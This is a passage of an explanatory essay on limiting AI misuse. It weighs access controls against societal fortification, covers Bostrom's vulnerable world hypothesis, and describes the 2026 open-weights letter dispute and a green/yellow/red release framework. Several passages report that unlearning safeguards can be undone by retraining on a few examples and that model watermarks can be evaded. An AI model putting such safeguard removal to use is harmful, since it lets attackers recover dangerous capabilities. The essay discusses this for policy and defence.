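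The rule is sensible about which capabilities should spread, but it doesn't address whether anyone can stop the others from spreading. Even if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a capability should not spread, Toner could be right that nobody can prevent it for long.

The answer can also change as defences improve. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s American programme that failed to build a reliable shield against nuclear missiles. Such a shield has to stop almost every missile, because one can destroy a city, but defences against a contagious disease can succeed without blocking every infection. If a country had clean air in its buildings and respirators for its essential workers, some AI capabilities now too dangerous to publish might become tolerable. Fortification could then make restrictions unnecessary, as well as protecting people when restrictions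 fail.

### What if no defence is enough?

Toner's analogy shows that access control can fail, but not that fortification would succeed. If people could make nuclear bombs from ordinary soil, controlling uranium would be hopeless, but so would fortifying every city against a nuclear explosion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this possibility in a 2019 paper on his "vulnerable world hypothesis". He compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball" that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes his threshold for devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than 50% in global economic output lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, compared with the 100 deaths in the definition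 of mass harm that RAND reproduces.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little ability to prevent crimes, there is no effective global government, and people's motives vary so widely that a few will want to cause destruction. Bostrom concludes that making such a world safe would generally require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He treats the hypothesis as an open question.

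A calculation shows why the policing would have to be so thorough. Suppose 100 people a year are willing and able to launch a devastating attack, and fortification limits each attempt to a 1% chance of success. If police stop 90 of the 100, ten attempts a year remain, and there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds within a decade. To bring that chance below 10%, police would have to stop 99 of the 100. That might require watching nearly everyone in every country.

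Such surveillance would itself be dangerous, because a government could use it to crush opposition and might then be impossible to remove. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and he warned against relying too much on governance. The evidence so far does not settle whether AI will produce a black ball. The cyberattacks of 2026 were far below Bostrom's threshold. An engineered pandemic is a more plausible candidate, but beginners using AI still struggled in the laboratory in 2025.

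Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed instead in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* that inventors speed up work on technologies that favour defence, such as air filtering, early detection of disease and more secure software. These protect people without requiring an authority to decide who can be trusted, so they reduce both the danger of attack and the temptation to build a surveillance state.

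Buterin's approach works only if the defensive technologies arrive in time. In a January 2025 follow-up, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, if milder measures such as legal liability were not enough. So even a leading supporter of defensive technology would consider a drastic delay in an emergency.

### Defences that survive the spread of a model

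Against most threats, defenders have options besides surveillance and fortification. Material controls work best against nuclear weapons and can help against pathogens. Policing can help against any attacker who leaves a trace. The two also support each other, because a supplier who reports a suspicious order gives the police a lead.

However, AI may weaken policing. An attacker who can get help from a downloaded model no longer has to recruit a specialist who might report him. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which could encourage people who expect to escape punishment.

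Researchers are working on ways to trace the models themselves. A developer can put a hidden mark in a model's weights or outputs, or investigators can compare a modified model with known ones to work out which it came from. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes these methods. People can evade them, but they can still help investigators trace a harmful model's origin. Knowing which model an attacker used would not identify the attacker.

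Developers can also publish a model that never learned the most dangerous material. The Singapore Consensus describes careful selection of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release. Training a model to forget dangerous material is much less reliable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have defeated leading methods for doing this by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

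Filtering training data is a form of access control that lasts after a model is published and requires no surveillance of users, so it is an exception to the argument's second step. But it protects society only if every developer of a sufficiently capable open model does it, because attackers can download any model whose developer did not. Attackers can also give a filtered model dangerous documents found elsewhere.

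In the earlier invented example, AI raised the number of capable attackers to 100 a year, of whom ten succeeded. Suppose filtered models halve the number who become capable, suppliers turn away half of those, and police catch half of the rest. That leaves 12 or 13 attempts a year. Fortification then has to lower the success rate from 10% to 8% to bring successes back to one a year. Without the other measures, it would have to lower the rate to 1%. The benefit would be smaller if the most skilled attackers were also the best at evading suppliers and police.

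How much remains besides fortification depends on the kind of attack.

| Kind of attack | Useful controls after a capable model spreads | Is fortification the only defence left? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Policing, and limits on large amounts of computing power | Nearly |
| Engineered pathogen | DNA screening, policing and filtered training data | No, but the other controls have large gaps |
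| Nuclear weapon | Control of fissile material | No, and fortification is much the weaker defence |

### The open-weights letter

In July 2026 the argument over open-weight models became a public dispute between AI companies. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the cause was the Chinese model Kimi K3, which performed nearly as well as leading American models. Reports suggested that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

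On 24 July a group of companies published an open letter, which appears on Microsoft's page *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the effort, that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to decline.

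The signatories acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer cannot recall a released model and modified versions are hard to trace. They opposed a ban because defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and because outsiders can examine an open model and find its weaknesses. They also argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since someone could breach or misuse them without outsiders noticing.

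The attack on Hugging Face supports the point about defenders, because the company had to fall back on an open model. But the letter's reasoning is weaker for organisations that cannot act on what a model finds. A hospital gains little from a list of flaws if it has no staff to fix them, while an attacker may need only one flaw.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement on the website of Anthropic. He said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. A ban on their use by American businesses would not prevent attacks, he argued, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for three other measures:

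- The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against large-scale distillation.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo compulsory safety testing before release.

The first two mainly addressed his greater fear, that authoritarian governments would overtake the United States in AI. The third was his main answer to terrorism and other misuse.

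Amodei doubted that wide access would necessarily help defenders more than attackers. He worried most about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted testing to settle such questions. Tests can measure what a model enables an attacker to do, but the balance between attack and defence also depends on whether hospitals install patches and governments stockpile masks, which tests can't show.

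Both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and many other signatories build products on them, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. Neither side wanted a general ban, and both favoured targeted action against unlawful distillation. They disagreed mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and whether the government should test models before release.

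Critics outside the letter attacked compulsory testing directly. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, compared a regulator to the offices that issue American driving licences. He predicted long queues and said America would be at a disadvantage because China would not adopt the same rules. Amodei's plan would shorten the queues by exempting less capable models. China is a harder problem, because American tests would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous model. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it would also be at risk.

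### When fortification is late or unequal

People who argue for fortification alone tend to assume that societies will build it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Some measures, such as plans for responding to cyberattacks, are fairly mature, but there is little evidence on how well most would work against AI-enabled threats. Defences can also depend on each other in ways that planners miss. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail.

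Spending on resilience is small compared with spending on AI. Britain's AI Security Institute offered grants totalling up to £4 million for projects to protect societal systems, and Microsoft and OpenAI created a $2 million fund. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but that covers other causes as well as AI resilience.

Markets tend to underfund these defences because people can benefit from them without paying. AI developers also bear only part of the cost of the harm their models cause. Bengio and colleagues list ways for governments to change this, including tax credits, promises to buy a product once someone develops it, and liability rules that make companies pay for more of the damage.

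Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have neglected resilience. Building it requires legislatures, agencies, local authorities and companies to work together for years, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the US federal government has become bad at such work. Restricting an AI company is easier, because the president can act alone and the burden falls on the company. This helps explain why politicians may choose restrictions even if fortification would do more good. The difficulty of building resilience also weakens the case for fortification, since it can't protect people if governments repeatedly fail to carry it out.

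Poorer countries are likely to be exposed for longer. In a 2025 World Economic Forum survey, 15% of respondents in Europe and North America lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure, compared with 36% in Africa and 42% in Latin America. The survey measured confidence rather than preparedness, but a country with few security staff and old equipment will probably take longer to repair its systems.

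Restricting models can worsen this inequality. Most of Project Glasswing's first partners were large American companies, and a hospital in Kenya or Peru may have no way to join such a programme. If the hospital's technicians have the hardware, they can use an open-weight model and adapt it to local languages and systems. But publishing the model also gives it to anyone who wants to attack that hospital. Poorer countries therefore need help with repairs and equipment as well as access to models.

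### Combining the defences

Expert bodies increasingly recommend combining access control and fortification. The first Singapore Consensus, in 2025, divided research into three areas: assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after deployment. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. For biology, the 2026 edition recommends filtering training data, measuring how much models help attackers, and screening DNA orders worldwide. It is a research agenda, not a policy, and its contributors disagree about which work should come first.

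It also notes that societies become more resilient through practice, but catastrophes offer few chances to practise. Its contributors therefore want governments to learn from today's smaller cyber incidents before more capable models arrive.

The framework by Tse and colleagues turns the combination into a rule for deciding whether to publish a model. The Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI wrote it with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Under the framework, a developer assesses where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it could do after a skilled attacker has removed its safeguards. The developer then compares the resulting danger with society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, and should not publish the weights if the danger exceeds that capacity.

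The result puts a model in one of three zones. A developer can publish a green model with ordinary precautions. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, perhaps to approved researchers first. A red model stays unpublished until the developer has reassessed it. If a published model later turns out to be red, nobody can recall it, so other organisations have to limit the damage.

Under this approach, a model can be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable once society has improved its defences. It also takes into account that publication can strengthen those defences, because defenders get the model too. But it relies on an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, which gives a developer considerable freedom when assessing its own model.

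Judging each release separately can also hide a growing danger. A common test is how much risk a new model adds to what people can already do with existing ones. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, each may look acceptable, but together they raise it by 63%. Both Tse and colleagues and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warn about this effect.

The hardest question is which country's resilience should decide whether a model is released. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of the society that receives the model, but every country receives an open-weight model at once. A developer could judge by the least prepared country, but that might rule out most releases of powerful open models. Judging by a better prepared country would expose less prepared ones to risks they had not accepted.

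The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release because Z.ai let approved security partners test the model before publishing its weights. But the two-week delay gave hospitals and power companies almost no time to prepare.
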